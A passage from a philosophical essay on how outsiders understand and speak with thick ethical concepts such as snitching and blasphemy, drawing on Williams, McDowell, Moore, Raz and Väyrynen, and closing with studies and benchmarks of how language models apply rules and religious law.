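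Such examples show that a short description fails, but they leave open whether a very long one would succeed. McDowell took from Wittgenstein a more general reason for doubting that people rely on a formula. A pupil is taught to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. He may sincerely say that he is still adding 2. His earlier answers therefore never proved that a mechanism in his mind would keep him following the rule.

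McDowell, quoting the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, says that the rest of us agree because we share "routes of interest and feeling" and a sense of what is similar to what. He thinks arithmetic depends on this as much as ethics does, although the dependence is easier to overlook in arithmetic. He also considers how a child who hears a word applied to a few cases, with some talk about why, soon applies it to others. If she is following a hidden formula, we have to explain how she guessed it from so little, which is at least as hard as explaining how she applies the word without one.

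These considerations apply to every word, including "red" and "chair", so they can't show by themselves that anyone must understand a *value* to use "courageous". They do remove a reason to think there must be a value-free formula behind the word. Examples are still needed to show that the similarity people respond to is evaluative. Snitching seems to be one, since the windowsill and the housemaster's office have little in common apart from what the pupils care about. *Gopa* is not, at least as Gibbard describes it, because a visitor could apply that word by checking who died and whether there was danger. Williams claims, and needs to claim, only that it is very plausible, and certainly possible, that an observer has to understand the value behind some ethical concepts in order to use them.

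McDowell's argument is also compatible with some ways of dividing a thick concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone might analyse "chaste" into a description and the concept *morally good*, and hold that being morally good is a real property which helps to determine what the word covers. An outsider would then need to understand moral goodness to learn the word, as McDowell requires. His argument works against treating the evaluation as an attitude added afterwards, and against the view that some value-free description happens to cover exactly the same acts. The difference between the remaining analyses is small for a visitor, because all of them require her to understand an evaluation.

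Scanlon (2003), in *Thickness and Theory*, raises a difficulty for the further claim that thick concepts show ethics to be objective. Williams had said that the world guides their application. Scanlon replies that if we can tell where a concept applies only through its evaluative point, then guidance by the world doesn't make it objective unless the evaluations behind it are objective too. Nadia and the pupils agree on nearly every case of snitching, but a sceptic could attribute all of this agreement to their having the same concern in view.

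### Understanding the point and sharing it

If McDowell is right, a visitor must understand the point of a thick concept, but it doesn't follow that she must share it. In the 1981 paper, as Croom quotes it, McDowell denies that one could master the word "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". But one can try to make sense of a community's admiration without sharing it. Concluding that the visitor must share it requires the further premise that nobody can understand a way of valuing things without valuing them in that way. Williams calls this basically a Wittgensteinian idea, and recalls first hearing it from Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch in a seminar in the 1950s.

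It is easy to assume without noticing that mastering an ethical word requires sharing its values. Croom begins by saying that a person who masters "courageous" must be able to understand why some acts count and others don't, and ends by saying that mastery requires "a moral upbringing, moral eyes". An anthropologist might understand why some acts count as courageous without having either.

McDowell's account of virtue gives some support to the premise. Suppose a kind woman misses a party to comfort a friend. McDowell holds that while she sees the friend's trouble as a virtuous person does, the party's attractions give her no reason to go, rather than a reason that is outweighed. Someone who notices the same trouble but goes to the party must have an appreciation of the situation that is clouded in some way. By this standard, Nadia can't see the cigarettes on the windowsill quite as the pupils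 do, because the sight doesn't move her as it moves them.

But this account explains what makes virtuous people act, and applying a word correctly requires less. McDowell says that a kind person need not have the concept of kindness. He also allows in a footnote that someone may appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking without being inside it, if it has "a sufficient affinity" with her own. Williams complains that McDowell draws no consequences from this possibility and ignores conflict between cultures.

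The condition about affinity helps to explain how imaginative grasp works and where it might fail. Nadia has never cared about snitching, but she knows what it is to be loyal to friends and to resent people who have power over her. She only has to imagine having these feelings in the pupils' situation. Smyth describes a similar exercise in *The inevitability of inauthenticity*, proposing that when we look at one of our own dispositions from outside, we simulate the reasoning of someone who lacks it but has many of our others. A visitor does the reverse, simulating someone who has a concern that she lacks. If nothing in her own life were comparable to that concern, it is hard to see what she could base the simulation on.

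The visitor needs to know more than whether insiders approve of what the word describes. Davis (2022), in *Thick concepts and reasons for action*, points out that we worry about people who are extravagant with money but would think less of a Christmas pantomime without extravagant costumes. A foreigner who had learned only that "extravagant" is a criticism would misread a review that praised the pantomime's extravagant costumes. If she understood what people have in mind when they use the word, she could work out why it is sometimes praise.

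Nadia can also judge a case correctly when the pupils get it wrong. Suppose the staff search a dormitory an hour after Tom was seen leaving the housemaster's office, and everyone calls Tom a snitch. Nadia knows that he went to ask about a train ticket. She can predict that the pupils will shun him, but she can also tell, without any loyalty to their code, that he has done nothing wrong by its standard. The pupils would agree with her if they learned about the ticket.

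Cases that divide the pupils are harder. Two boys are alone in a room when a window breaks, and one of them truthfully tells the housemaster, "It wasn't me." Some pupils think he has in effect named the other boy, while the rest think that nobody has to take the blame for someone else. McDowell says that in disputes like this the arguments run out and people are left saying "Don't you see?" Nadia can follow the arguments and add to them, and she may have a view about which answer fits the code better. But if the dispute is about how much loyalty pupils *ought* to show one another, they will settle it by deciding what they care about, and imagining their current concern may not tell her what they should decide.

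### Engaged and disengaged grasp

Moore distinguishes understanding a thick concept from being able to use it as one's own, and in other work calls these disengaged and engaged grasp. A person with a disengaged grasp can recognise when the concept applies and understand people who apply it. A person with an engaged grasp can also do this, but is prepared to apply the concept in her own thinking and conduct, and so shares the concerns that give it its point. Nadia has a disengaged grasp of snitching, while the pupils have an engaged one.

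The 2003 essay is about people who move from one to the other. Williams had argued that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge, and his example was chastity, a concept that modern societies have given up or drifted away from. Moore holds that people who abandon a concept can still understand it "just as an anthropologist or a historian" understands an outlook they don't share, and can even see that their old judgements were knowledge. A former pupil who returns to the school as a teacher has forgotten nothing about snitching, and would probably judge a new case better than Nadia, but he has lost the confidence in the concept that he would need to think in its terms again.

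Moore says that nobody can use a thick concept without taking on certain practical commitments, and contrasts such concepts with those of Euclidean geometry. We now know that physical space isn't Euclidean, but a mathematician can still use Euclidean concepts for purely theoretical purposes. Moore thinks that thick concepts have no such use, and that someone who merely understands one relates to it roughly as we relate to a word that we mention without using.

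Moore (2006), in *Maxims and thick ethical concepts*, puts thick concepts to work in a reconstruction of Kant's idea of a maxim, which is roughly the principle on which a person acts. Alan Thomas, replying in *Maxims and Thick Ethical Concepts*, finds three separable parts in the strategy:

1. Moore accepts that there is no pure practical reason, since reasons for action must connect with people's existing motives.
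2. He adds that possessing a concept within a social practice brings commitments, some of them practical.
3. He treats living by concepts as continuous with the general project of making rational sense of things.

Thomas considers the position one of the most interesting in current metaethics, and describes its second part as a concession that softens the first. Presumably the idea is that someone who has grown up making and keeping promises doesn't need pure reason to motivate her to keep them, because she acquired the commitment along with the concept.

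This second part depends heavily on the words "within a social practice". If merely possessing a concept brought practical commitments, Nadia would either have to live by the pupils' code or fail to possess their concept, and neither is true of her. Moore needs disengaged grasp to count as real understanding, or his account of commitment would rule out the anthropologist he uses as an example.

There is probably no sharp line between engaged and disengaged grasp. After a year at the school, Nadia may briefly feel contempt for the boy with the cigarettes before she remembers that she disapproves of the code. If so, she has begun to share a concern that she would reject on reflection, and it seems arbitrary to call her grasp wholly engaged or wholly disengaged.

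### Whether the visitor has a reason

Even if an act is snitching, that may not give Nadia any reason to avoid it. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn raises a general form of this worry. Racist and sexist words also express thick concepts. If correctly applying a thick concept yields a truth that gives reasons, then anyone who admits that such a word applies seems to have some reason to despise or ridicule the people it describes. Blackburn's solution is to split the concept so that we can accept the description without the attitude.

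Williams had rejected the split, but he had another answer available. According to Moore, he accepted internalism about reasons, the view that a person can have a reason to do something only if that reason is grounded in one of her motivations, such as a desire, a value or a commitment. Combined with his view that ethical knowledge is local, this suggests that people inside a community may have reason to be guided by its concepts while outsiders have none. The pupils would then have a reason not to snitch, and Nadia could agree with them about what snitching is and report the bullies with a clear conscience.

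Ulrike Heuer argues that this combination, though initially attractive, is untenable because internalism about reasons is incompatible with Williams's understanding of thick concepts. Heuer concludes only that internalism can't be used to answer Blackburn, and does not offer another answer.

An insider who has stopped caring about the code poses a problem for Williams. Leo has been at the school for six years and uses the word "snitch" as fluently as anybody, but the code no longer matters to him. Suppose that leaving a rival's cigarettes on the windowsill would be snitching. If this gives Leo a reason not to do it, then his reason doesn't depend on his motives, and internalism is false. If it gives him no reason, then the concept can apply in full but guide only people who have a suitable motive. That begins to resemble the theory Williams rejected, which splits the concept into a description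 and an attitude.

Williams could reply that he says only that a thick concept "often provides someone with a reason for action", and that what reason it provides, and to whom, depends on the situation. He could also say that Leo has become an outsider, who understands the concept but no longer uses it as his own. Both replies are consistent with internalism, but the second oddly releases Leo from the code just when the other pupils most want to hold him to it.

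If Heuer is right, Nadia can't excuse herself from the code just by saying she doesn't share its values. She needs an argument that the concept is a bad guide for anyone, including the pupils. Such an argument is easy to find, since the code leaves younger children at the mercy of older ones. Scanlon observes that there are many thick concepts one would not want to use. None of this affects her ability to tell which acts are snitching.

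### The visitor and the hermeneutic observer

Hart's hermeneutic observer has much in common with Williams's observer, since each understands people whose commitments he need not share. They differ in several ways:

| | Hart's hermeneutic observer | Williams's observer |
|---|---|---|
| What he studies | A rule that people treat as a standard | A concept that people use to describe and evaluate |
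| What he has to understand | That people treat the rule as a reason, and what it requires | Also why they group these particular acts together |
| What he lacks | Acceptance of the rule | Identification with the concept |
| How he handles a new case | Often by consulting a text, a ruling or settled practice | By imagining the insiders' concern |
| What he can say about an insider's verdict | That it applies a rule the insiders accept | That it is true |

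The second row marks the most important difference. An observer can describe the rule about hats in church perfectly well without knowing why people have it, but he will sooner or later misapply the word "snitching" if he doesn't know why the pupils object to it. The contrast is not absolute, because an observer who wonders whether a child's pedal car breaks a rule against vehicles in the park needs some idea of what the rule is for, and if a law forbids cruel punishments, he is in the same position as Williams's observer.

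This partly fills a gap in Hart's reply to Dworkin, which did not explain how an observer could say which of two judges had applied a moral test correctly. Hart's observer could, like Nadia, imagine sharing the judges' concern. But like her, he would be unable to resolve disputes that the judges can settle only by deciding what to care about.

The last row shows that disagreement affects the two observers differently. Hart's observer can think a rule wicked without casting doubt on whether it exists or what follows from it. Williams's observer can call the locals' judgements true only if those judgements don't imply that everyone ought to live by the concept. A visitor who thinks they do imply this has to say that the locals speak falsely even when they apply their word correctly.

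Disengaged grasp also differs from detachment in Raz's sense. Grasp is a lasting ability, which Nadia has even when asleep, while detachment is a feature of a statement made on a particular occasion. The clerk with the printed sheet can make detached statements with hardly any grasp of the rules.

A person who gives detached advice about new cases needs at least a disengaged grasp of the concepts involved. Raz's Catholic could not have told his friend about the fallen wire without knowing how rabbinical law works. But Moore probably would not extend Raz's model to thick concepts. Raz's adviser uses "should" in its ordinary sense without taking on any commitment. Moore holds that using a thick concept brings practical commitments unless the speaker is playing a role, and that someone who merely understands the concept need only mention it. Hart had suggested much the same to Kelsen about legal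 scholars, and Kelsen rejected the suggestion.

If a new pupil asked Nadia about the cigarettes, "That would be snitching" would sound like a natural answer, and he probably wouldn't conclude that she had come to accept the code. But if Moore is right, she can't say that in her own voice, though she can say "They would call that snitching".

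## The unbeliever asked whether a film is blasphemous: detached speech with ethical concepts

Nadia only needs to say what the pupils would call snitching, because nobody is waiting for her verdict. An insider who asks an outsider for advice does want a verdict. Suppose Marek, a devout Catholic, wants to see a new film but will stay home if it is blasphemous. He asks his friend Helen, a film critic who has seen it and does not believe in God. In the scene that worries him, a priest trapped by snow in a mountain chapel feeds a starving dog the last of the consecrated bread, which Catholics believe is the body of Christ.

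### With a ruling and without one

Suppose first that the bishops' film office has declared the film blasphemous and told Catholics not to see it, but Marek missed the announcement. Helen tells him, "You shouldn't see it." She is in much the same position as Raz's Catholic adviser on rabbinical law. She relies on a document that Marek could check, and neither of them supposes that she accepts the bishops' authority. She could give the same advice without having seen the film.

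The resemblance is weaker if she says "It's blasphemous." When a council bans parking in a street, the ban makes it true that nobody may park there. The bishops' ruling may likewise make it true that Marek ought to stay away. But Catholics think that an office that calls a film blasphemous has either recognised an insult to God that was already there or made a mistake. A Catholic who had seen the film could obey the ruling and still believe that the office got it wrong. The ruling therefore settles what Marek should do, but it is only evidence, perhaps very good evidence, that the film is blasphemous.

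Now suppose no authority has said anything about the film. Helen might try a rule of thumb, such as counting a film as blasphemous if it shows someone misusing a holy object. By that rule, a pious film about a martyr whose killers wreck the altar would be blasphemous, and a comedy that merely makes the saints look ridiculous would not. As McDowell argued about thick concepts in general, she needs to know what insiders care about. The evaluative point of the concept of blasphemy is roughly that God and holy things deserve reverence.

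With that in mind, Helen concludes that the film takes the sacrament very seriously, and she tells Marek that it isn't blasphemous. The director doesn't treat the scene as a joke. The priest hesitates for a long time before kneeling in front of the dog, and the scene wouldn't work if the audience took the bread for ordinary bread. Marek may reply that giving the host to an animal on screen is irreverent however solemnly it is filmed. Helen could contribute to that argument even though she thinks the host is just a wafer.

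### Raz on concepts of false values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls thick concepts parochial because they tend to have a point only within a particular evaluative outlook. Being industrious, for instance, seems to count as a virtue only within an outlook such as the Protestant work ethic. If "blasphemous" is parochial, one might doubt whether Helen has mastered it.

Raz (2001), in *The Practice of Value*, gives some reason to think she can. He agrees that people can appreciate most values only with concepts that a culture has produced. He also agrees with McDowell that nobody can explain such concepts in value-free terms. Even if a value-free description happened to pick out all the right things, we could not learn from it why they belong together, or what else would belong with them if the world were different.

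But Raz thinks people can understand a value without living by it. He holds that many values come into existence only when a social practice sustains them, and that they can then outlast the practice. The practices behind Greek tragedy disappeared long ago, yet its forms of excellence still exist, and people can know about them from records alone. An outsider who learns about a living religion from its members has a much easier task.

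Helen has a further difficulty because she thinks the value behind the concept is an illusion. Raz says understanding a concept of a false value requires seeing how it fits with the other ideas in the same system of belief, and how it connects, or is at least meant to connect, with real values. So Helen must know how blasphemy is related to holiness, sacraments and sin, and must also relate it to things she takes seriously herself, such as contempt and ingratitude. It might help her to imagine how she would feel if a neighbour used her father's ashes to grit an icy path.

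On this view, Helen's unbelief does not by itself put her at a disadvantage. Raz even says that people who find that their understanding of value rests on concepts of false values, such as religious ones, will realise that it is defective and needs revising. Marek would no doubt say that Helen's understanding is the defective one, but they can discuss the dog without settling that.

Raz holds that a concept of a false value cannot have instances. If blasphemy is such a concept, then no film is blasphemous, even one that jeers at the Mass from beginning to end. If Marek asked Helen about that film and she spoke for herself, she would have to answer "No", which would be useless to him. According to Raz's theory of detached statements, she can instead say "It's blasphemous" from Marek's point of view, as the Catholic adviser says "You should leave your keys at home" from his friend's.

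### "Not a word of mine"

Some people in Helen's position would rather not use the word "blasphemous" at all. In April 1895, during Oscar Wilde's libel case against the Marquess of Queensberry, Queensberry's barrister, Edward Carson, cross-examined Wilde about a story in an undergraduate magazine in which a priest poisons a boy with communion wine while reciting the words of the sacrament. Famous Trials' *Wilde was questioned on cross-examination by Queensberry's defense attorney, Edward Carson* records the exchange. Carson asked four times whether Wilde considered the story, or the priest's use of the sacrament, blasphemous. Wilde replied that the story violated every artistic canon of beauty, that it filled him with disgust, that it was disgusting, and finally that it was horrible. He added, "'Blasphemous' is not a word of mine."

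We should not rely too heavily on the exact words. The Advocate (2003) reported that only heavily abbreviated versions of the trial record were available until the British Library acquired the stenographer's complete one. The version on Famous Trials appears to be one of the abbreviated ones, since it runs several of Wilde's answers together. Wilde also had tactical reasons to avoid the question. Answering "Yes" would have helped Carson link him with a blasphemous magazine, while "No" might have shocked the jury.

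Even so, the reported answer is interesting because Wilde refuses to say either "Yes" or "No". He almost certainly understood the word, and by a believer's standards the story is about as clear a case of blasphemy as there could be. If he just thought the word didn't apply, he could have said so.

### Where the evaluation lies

Philosophers disagree about how a word like "blasphemous" conveys an evaluation. On one view, the evaluation is part of the word's meaning, so "The film is blasphemous" is true only if the film is irreverent towards something sacred *and* is bad in some way for being so.

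This view runs into a problem if it also treats the descriptive part as sufficient. The British philosopher Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who admits that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must admit that it is rude, and so must accept a criticism of it. Eklund (2011), in *What are Thick Concepts?*, replies with the example of "lewd". If overt displays of sexuality are lewd by definition, and lewd things are bad by definition, then anyone who knows English must agree that overt displays of sexuality are bad, but many fluent speakers don't. Similarly, Helen can see that a film mocks the Mass without having to concede that this makes it any worse.

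Foot allowed that someone might reject the whole practice of praising and blaming people for their manners. Foot said a dispute over rudeness with such a person would "not so much break down as never begin". This fits Carson's attempts to get an answer out of Wilde, but it doesn't account for Helen, who also rejects the practice yet has been arguing with Marek about the dog all evening.

The evaluation could still be part of the meaning if no value-free description is sufficient. Väyrynen (2009) argues against this version too, in *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials*. His argument starts from what people say when they object to a thick concept, rather than think it doesn't apply in a particular case.

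Suppose the evaluation is part of what makes "The film is blasphemous" true. Helen thinks that irreverence does not make a film bad, so she should consider the sentence false and be willing to say "It isn't blasphemous." But if she says this about the film that jeers at the Mass, Marek will conclude that she finds the jeering too mild to count as blasphemy. Väyrynen's main example is "chaste". People who reject Catholic sexual morality don't want to call abstinence from extramarital sex chaste, but they don't want to say that it *isn't* chaste either, because that would make them sound like stricter Catholics who think that chastity also rules out desiring such sex.

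People who object to a concept are usually also unwilling to accept conditionals that use it, such as "If this film is blasphemous, so is that one." Yet on the simplest theory of conditionals, someone who thinks that nothing is blasphemous should regard that sentence as trivially true.

Väyrynen infers that the evaluation is not part of the conventional truth conditions of "blasphemous". Speakers convey it by using the word, even in a denial. An objector can still reject the evaluation, but needs a longer sentence, such as "It isn't blasphemous; irreverence doesn't make a film bad in any way." Väyrynen thinks "isn't" works here as "not" does in "He's not rich, he's filthy rich", where the speaker objects to the other person's choice of words, not to the claim that the man has money.

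He also compares two concessions. "It may well be blasphemous, though it's none the worse for that" sounds odd to some people, but everyone can see what the speaker means. "It may well be blasphemous, though it isn't irreverent about anything" suggests that the speaker doesn't know the word. If badness were part of the meaning of "blasphemous", as irreverence is, we would expect the two remarks to sound equally confused.

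Some philosophers take an intermediate position, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that linguistic convention attaches the evaluation to the word but the evaluation does not affect whether a sentence containing the word is true. The evidence from denials fits this position too. The position may even fit better with another of Väyrynen's observations, that thick words tend to convey their evaluation whatever the speaker intends, since an ordinary implicature, such as the endorsement Mullins finds in "ought", is easier to cancel.

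"Blasphemous" is a less clear example than "chaste", though. Atheists sometimes say without embarrassment that "Nothing is blasphemous, because nothing is sacred". Väyrynen distinguishes objections to a concept's evaluation from objections to its theology, and suggests that "sinful" may attract the theological kind. If blasphemy requires a God who can be insulted, Helen has a non-evaluative reason to think nothing is blasphemous. But if it requires only that people hold something sacred, she can apply the concept as readily as Marek can.

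She can give advice in either case. A castle guide who doesn't believe in ghosts can tell a nervous visitor which bedroom is haunted, and "haunted" need not be an evaluative term. The guide has to speak from a point of view she doesn't share because she thinks no room is really haunted.

Whether Helen can say "It's blasphemous" without evaluating the film therefore depends on whether the evaluation is part of the sentence's meaning. If Väyrynen is right that it isn't, her statement contains no evaluation and may simply be true, although a stranger who overheard her would probably think she disapproved. If the evaluation is part of the meaning, the sentence does evaluate the film, and she can use it honestly only by speaking in a detached way. Marek will draw the same practical conclusion either way.

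### Inverted commas

Hare would have described Helen's answer differently. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he noticed that people sometimes use "ought" as if in inverted commas, alluding to other people's value judgements without making one of their own. Writers can do this with scare quotes and speakers with tone of voice. Carpentier points out that when Golding read Kelsen's legal scholars as mentioning normative words, he was in effect treating them as using Hare's "ought" in inverted commas, a reading Kelsen rejected. On Hare's account, Helen's answer would mean that the film is what Catholics call "blasphemous".

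That works if the bishops' office has ruled, because some Catholics have then called the film blasphemous. Without a ruling, Helen can only be talking about what Catholics would call it, and they might be wrong. Suppose the trailer shows the dog eating the bread but leaves out the priest's hesitation and his kneeling, and parishes across the country denounce the film without seeing it. The film is now "blasphemous" in inverted commas. Helen, who has seen it, still thinks it is not blasphemous by Catholic standards, and her opinion is more useful to Marek than a count of the denunciations.

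One could amend the reading so that Helen is talking about what Catholics would say if they had seen the film and thought about it carefully. But the obvious way for her to work that out is to ask whether the film treats the host with contempt, just as she did before. The inverted commas then reflect something about her attitude to the word, but they don't explain how she reached her verdict. They can also be rude. If Marek hears them in her voice, he may well think she is laughing at him, which he wouldn't if she said the word plainly.

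### "Legal" as a thick concept

Enoch and Toh (2013), in *Legal as a Thick Concept*, use an idea from ethics to explain law, proposing that "legally valid" is itself a thick concept. They observe that legal judgements look descriptive in some respects and normative in others, and a thick concept would account for both.

Topham (2016), in *Thick and Thin Concepts in Law*, quotes them at length. The descriptive content of "legal" consists of the social facts that make an act count as legal, which differ between countries. The evaluative content is harder to specify. They suggest that someone who calls an act legal may be committed to something like the view that those facts give certain officials a reason to permit it. They compare "legal" with "courageous". If we say that it was courageous of a woman to stand up to her boss, we imply that she overcame some fear and commit ourselves to a more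 general judgement, perhaps that overcoming fear is often the thing to do.

The proposal implies a way of sorting Hart's statements. A judge who accepts the law and declares a statute valid makes an internal statement, using "valid" both to describe and to evaluate, as Marek does with "blasphemous" when he calls a film that. An observer who says that English courts recognise whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts makes an external statement, describing the relevant facts without using the thick word. The lawyer who calls the abortion statute valid while despising it is in Helen's position, using a thick word whose evaluation she may not share. Enoch and Toh say that their proposal also clarifies detached statements and Kelsen's basic norm. Presumably the person who presupposes the basic norm supplies the evaluation.

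A thick term like "valid" carries an evaluation, which may be part of the word's meaning or something speakers only convey by using it. If it is part of the meaning, the lawyer needs something like Raz's detached speech to be honest. If speakers only convey it, she can state in her own voice that the statute is valid and make clear separately what she thinks of it, which would suit Hart's followers.

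"Valid" also does rather badly on the test that "chaste" and "blasphemous" pass. On Topham's account, a thick term carries its commitment even when someone uses it in a denial. But lawyers who loathe a statute will still discuss whether it is valid, without objecting to the word. They will say "I'm afraid it's valid", or "It isn't valid any more" after a court has struck it down, and neither remark misleads anyone about their values.

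Enoch and Toh could answer that "valid" expresses a modest evaluation of what officials have reason to do, which even opponents of a statute often accept. This answer would work for most lawyers, but not for the anarchist professor, who uses the word every day while denying that officials have any such reason. "Illegal" is a little more like "blasphemous". Some campaigners object to calling migrants "illegal" even when they agree that the migrants entered the country unlawfully.

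Topham takes the parallel between Hart and Williams further, arguing that observers who don't share the standpoint of people inside a legal system might identify its rule of recognition and still be unable to say what counts as a vehicle under the Road Traffic Act. That seems too pessimistic. In *Garner v Burr* (1951), an English court had to decide whether a poultry shed that a farmer had put on wheels and towed along the road was a vehicle. To reach a sensible answer, a visitor with no loyalty to English law would have to understand what the rules on wheels and tyres were for, but she could do that without caring about the roads.

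### Four differences between law and ethics

Ethics mostly lacks the sources that law has, so a lawyer can often look up the answer in a way that Helen cannot if the bishops have said nothing. But Raz's own example of the meat-eater and the vegetarian involves no enactments or rulings, so he evidently did not think that detached speech needs them. Lawyers also sometimes have to make the kind of judgement that Helen makes, even when they have a legal source. The American constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and a lawyer whose client faces a new method of execution has to judge whether it is cruel.

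English law used to contain the concept of blasphemy. In 1989 the British Board of Film Classification refused a certificate to *Visions of Ecstasy*, a short film about St Teresa of Ávila, because it thought the film would probably break the blasphemy law. Its examiners had to form a view about a new film whether or not they believed in God. The lack of sources makes detached ethical advice harder to give and more likely to be wrong, but not impossible.

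The absence of officials matters more. Topham reports Williams's observation that a court has to reach a decision, whereas people can leave an ordinary concept fuzzy. If lawyers disagree about the poultry shed, a judge will eventually rule, and after that even a lawyer who thinks the ruling absurd can tell farmers what the law is. If thoughtful Catholics disagree about the dog and no official settles the question, there may be no single answer from the Catholic point of view for Helen to give. She can explain what each side has noticed and say which seems closer to the point of the concept. But if she announces that the film *is* blasphemous, she has taken a side in a dispute among Catholics. Law has gaps like this too, as the passenger robbed on the steamboat found, but judges have the job of filling them.

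Lawyers also have a recognised role as advisers, and their clients do not expect them to approve of every law they explain. A film critic's role is to say whether films are good, so if Helen calls the film blasphemous in her column, most readers will take it as a criticism. But when she answers Marek's question, he can understand that she may not share the standards she is applying, in roughly the way a lawyer's client can. A teacher of comparative religion has something close to a lawyer's standing role. Without a role or a question of this kind, Helen can still say the same thing, but she will need to explain whose standards she is using.

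The last difference concerns what listeners know about the speaker. Marek knows that Helen is an unbeliever, as the Orthodox friend knows that his adviser is a Catholic. This knowledge would not help her if thick words conveyed their evaluation no matter what anyone knew. Racial slurs do seem to work like that. A decent person will not use a slur to answer a bigoted neighbour's question about someone's ancestry, even if the neighbour knows that she rejects his views, because the word insults people whatever the two of them understand by it. Detached use therefore does not carry over from law to slurs.

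Väyrynen thinks that objectionable thick words resemble slurs in this respect, but he allows that there may be a difference of degree, and with "blasphemous" the difference looks large. Helen can reasonably answer Marek, "Yes, it's blasphemous, and I enjoyed every minute." But if Marek tells his parish group that even Helen calls the film blasphemous, they will probably think she condemned it, which she didn't. The woman who tells her sister "My lawyer says I have an obligation not to provide an abortion" runs much less risk of misrepresenting the lawyer.

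## The language model asked what a rule or a religion requires

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation, one short piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Marek could have described the film to a model instead of asking Helen, and the Orthodox friend could ask one about his keys. The Catholic adviser was useful because he got rabbinical law right, and researchers can test whether a model gets it right too without settling what, if anything, the model believes.

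### New shoes and dirty feet

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether models apply rules as people do when a rule's wording and its purpose point in different directions. One of their examples is a rule against wearing shoes in an apartment, which someone introduced to keep the floor clean. It gives four cases:

| | Floor gets dirty | Floor stays clean |
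|---|---|---|
| Guest wears shoes | Dirty boots | Brand new shoes |
| Guest is barefoot | Very dirty feet | Clean feet |

Someone who goes only by the rule's wording will say that the guest in new shoes broke it and the guest with dirty feet didn't, while someone who goes only by its purpose will say the opposite. Earlier experiments found that people give weight to both, and that models' answers closely resembled people's. But the test cases were already on the web, so the models might have been repeating what they had seen in training.

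Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote a matching set of cases that did not exist when the models' training ended. In the new set, a disabled man with a service dog replaced a blind man who takes his guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs, and a squawking parrot replaced a naughty monkey. The researchers gave one set or the other to 115 people and to 240 separate runs each of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2. The people and the models rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the person in the story broke the rule.

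Wording and purpose both affected every model's ratings in the old and new cases. The researchers had predicted that people would treat the two sets alike, but people gave the wording slightly less weight in the new cases, where its estimated effect was 2.78 points instead of 3.08. All four models also gave the wording less weight in the new cases, and their drops were larger. A model is unlikely to have memorised a difference that the people who wrote the cases had not noticed.

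A second experiment used four newer and cheaper models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and varied the instructions and the direction of the rating scale. The models' average ratings still matched people's closely, with a median correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match, and a lowest of 0.775. These correlations make the models look slightly better than they are, because half of the cases are as easy as the dirty boots case. The finding that both wording and purpose affected the ratings is better evidence, because a model that considered only one of them could not have produced it.

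### Judging or predicting

Nunes and colleagues say that agreement with people is neither necessary nor sufficient for mastery of the concept of a rule. On their view, a model shows mastery if its answers carry over to new cases and respond to relevant differences, but stay much the same when someone rewords the instructions or gives the model more computing time.

This is close to the difference between the cricketer's judgement and the gambler's prediction. To separate the two, the researchers used a known effect of timing on human judgement. People who must answer within four seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose, while people who must wait fifteen seconds give more weight to its wording. A model that answers with a single number does the same amount of processing whatever the instructions say about time. Its answers should therefore stay the same under either instruction if it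 is applying the rule, and change as people's do if it is reproducing what people say.

The instructions about time made no difference to GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. Gemini Pro judged that a guest like the one with new shoes had broken the rule in 70% of the "delayed" runs but only 54% of the "hurried" ones. Claude 3 moved the same way, from 98% to 89%, and both shifts resembled those in people. But in cases like the dirty feet, Claude 3 gave *less* weight to purpose when hurried, whereas people give it more. The instructions affected all four of the newer, smaller models, two in the human pattern and two not, though these effects often appeared or disappeared depending on the wording of the prompt.

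A model that fails the test may still be able to apply the rule. Some of the prompts cast the model as a participant in a psychological study. If it answers like a hurried participant, it may just be following the prompt, just as an actor playing a drunk referee makes bad decisions on purpose.

The last experiment used models that can reason before answering, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied how much effort they put in. Extra effort made no detectable difference for most of them, although Sonnet 5 relied somewhat less on the rule's wording as effort rose. Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models, like people, apply rules fluently without having to reason their way to each answer. But in a small sample of the models' written reasoning, most of the discussion was about wording, and few passages mentioned the rule's purpose, even when only the purpose was at stake. A user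 who asks for the reasons behind a verdict may therefore get an incomplete account of what produced it.

Two features of these experiments limit what we can learn from them about advice. First, the stories state the purpose of each rule, whereas Nadia had no stated purpose to go on when it came to snitching. Second, the models' answers varied less than people's, even after the researchers adjusted the settings that control randomness. Where people disagree, someone who asks a model the same question several times may keep getting the same answer and conclude that the matter is settled.

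### The codes and the schools

An adviser on religious law has more written sources than one person could easily consult, and they often disagree. *FaithfulBench*, published in September 2026, tests whether a model's counsel fits the faith that the user professes, which was the Catholic adviser's task. Its 48 scenarios on Judaism are based on an eighteenth-century guide to virtue by Moshe Ḥaim Luzzatto, with separate authorities for strictly legal matters. *FaithfulBench* does not use the more obvious source, the sixteenth-century code of Jewish law called the *Shulḥan Arukh*, because no legal text can give accurate verdicts without its commentaries and the *responsa*, rabbis' written answers to particular questions. A code would also have turned every scenario into a legal problem. Where there is a genuine dispute, *FaithfulBench* defers to the person's own rabbi.

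So stating even a source-based norm can require a good deal of judgement, as well as facts that no source contains. A model's training text may include the whole law of Sabbath boundaries but not the fact that a storm brought the wire down last night. A competent answer to the friend would begin with a question about whether anyone had checked the wire.

Tests of Islamic law have concentrated on a different difficulty. The schools of jurisprudence give different answers to the same question. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) has 820 questions about a named school's ruling on some topic. For example, the Shafi'i school holds that praying the five daily prayers in congregation is a communal obligation, which enough members can fulfil for everybody. The Hanbali school considers it an individual obligation, and the Maliki school only recommends it. Since other schools' rulings appear among the wrong answers,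 a model needs more than a rough idea of what Muslims believe to do well. Another 800 questions test for bias towards a particular school.

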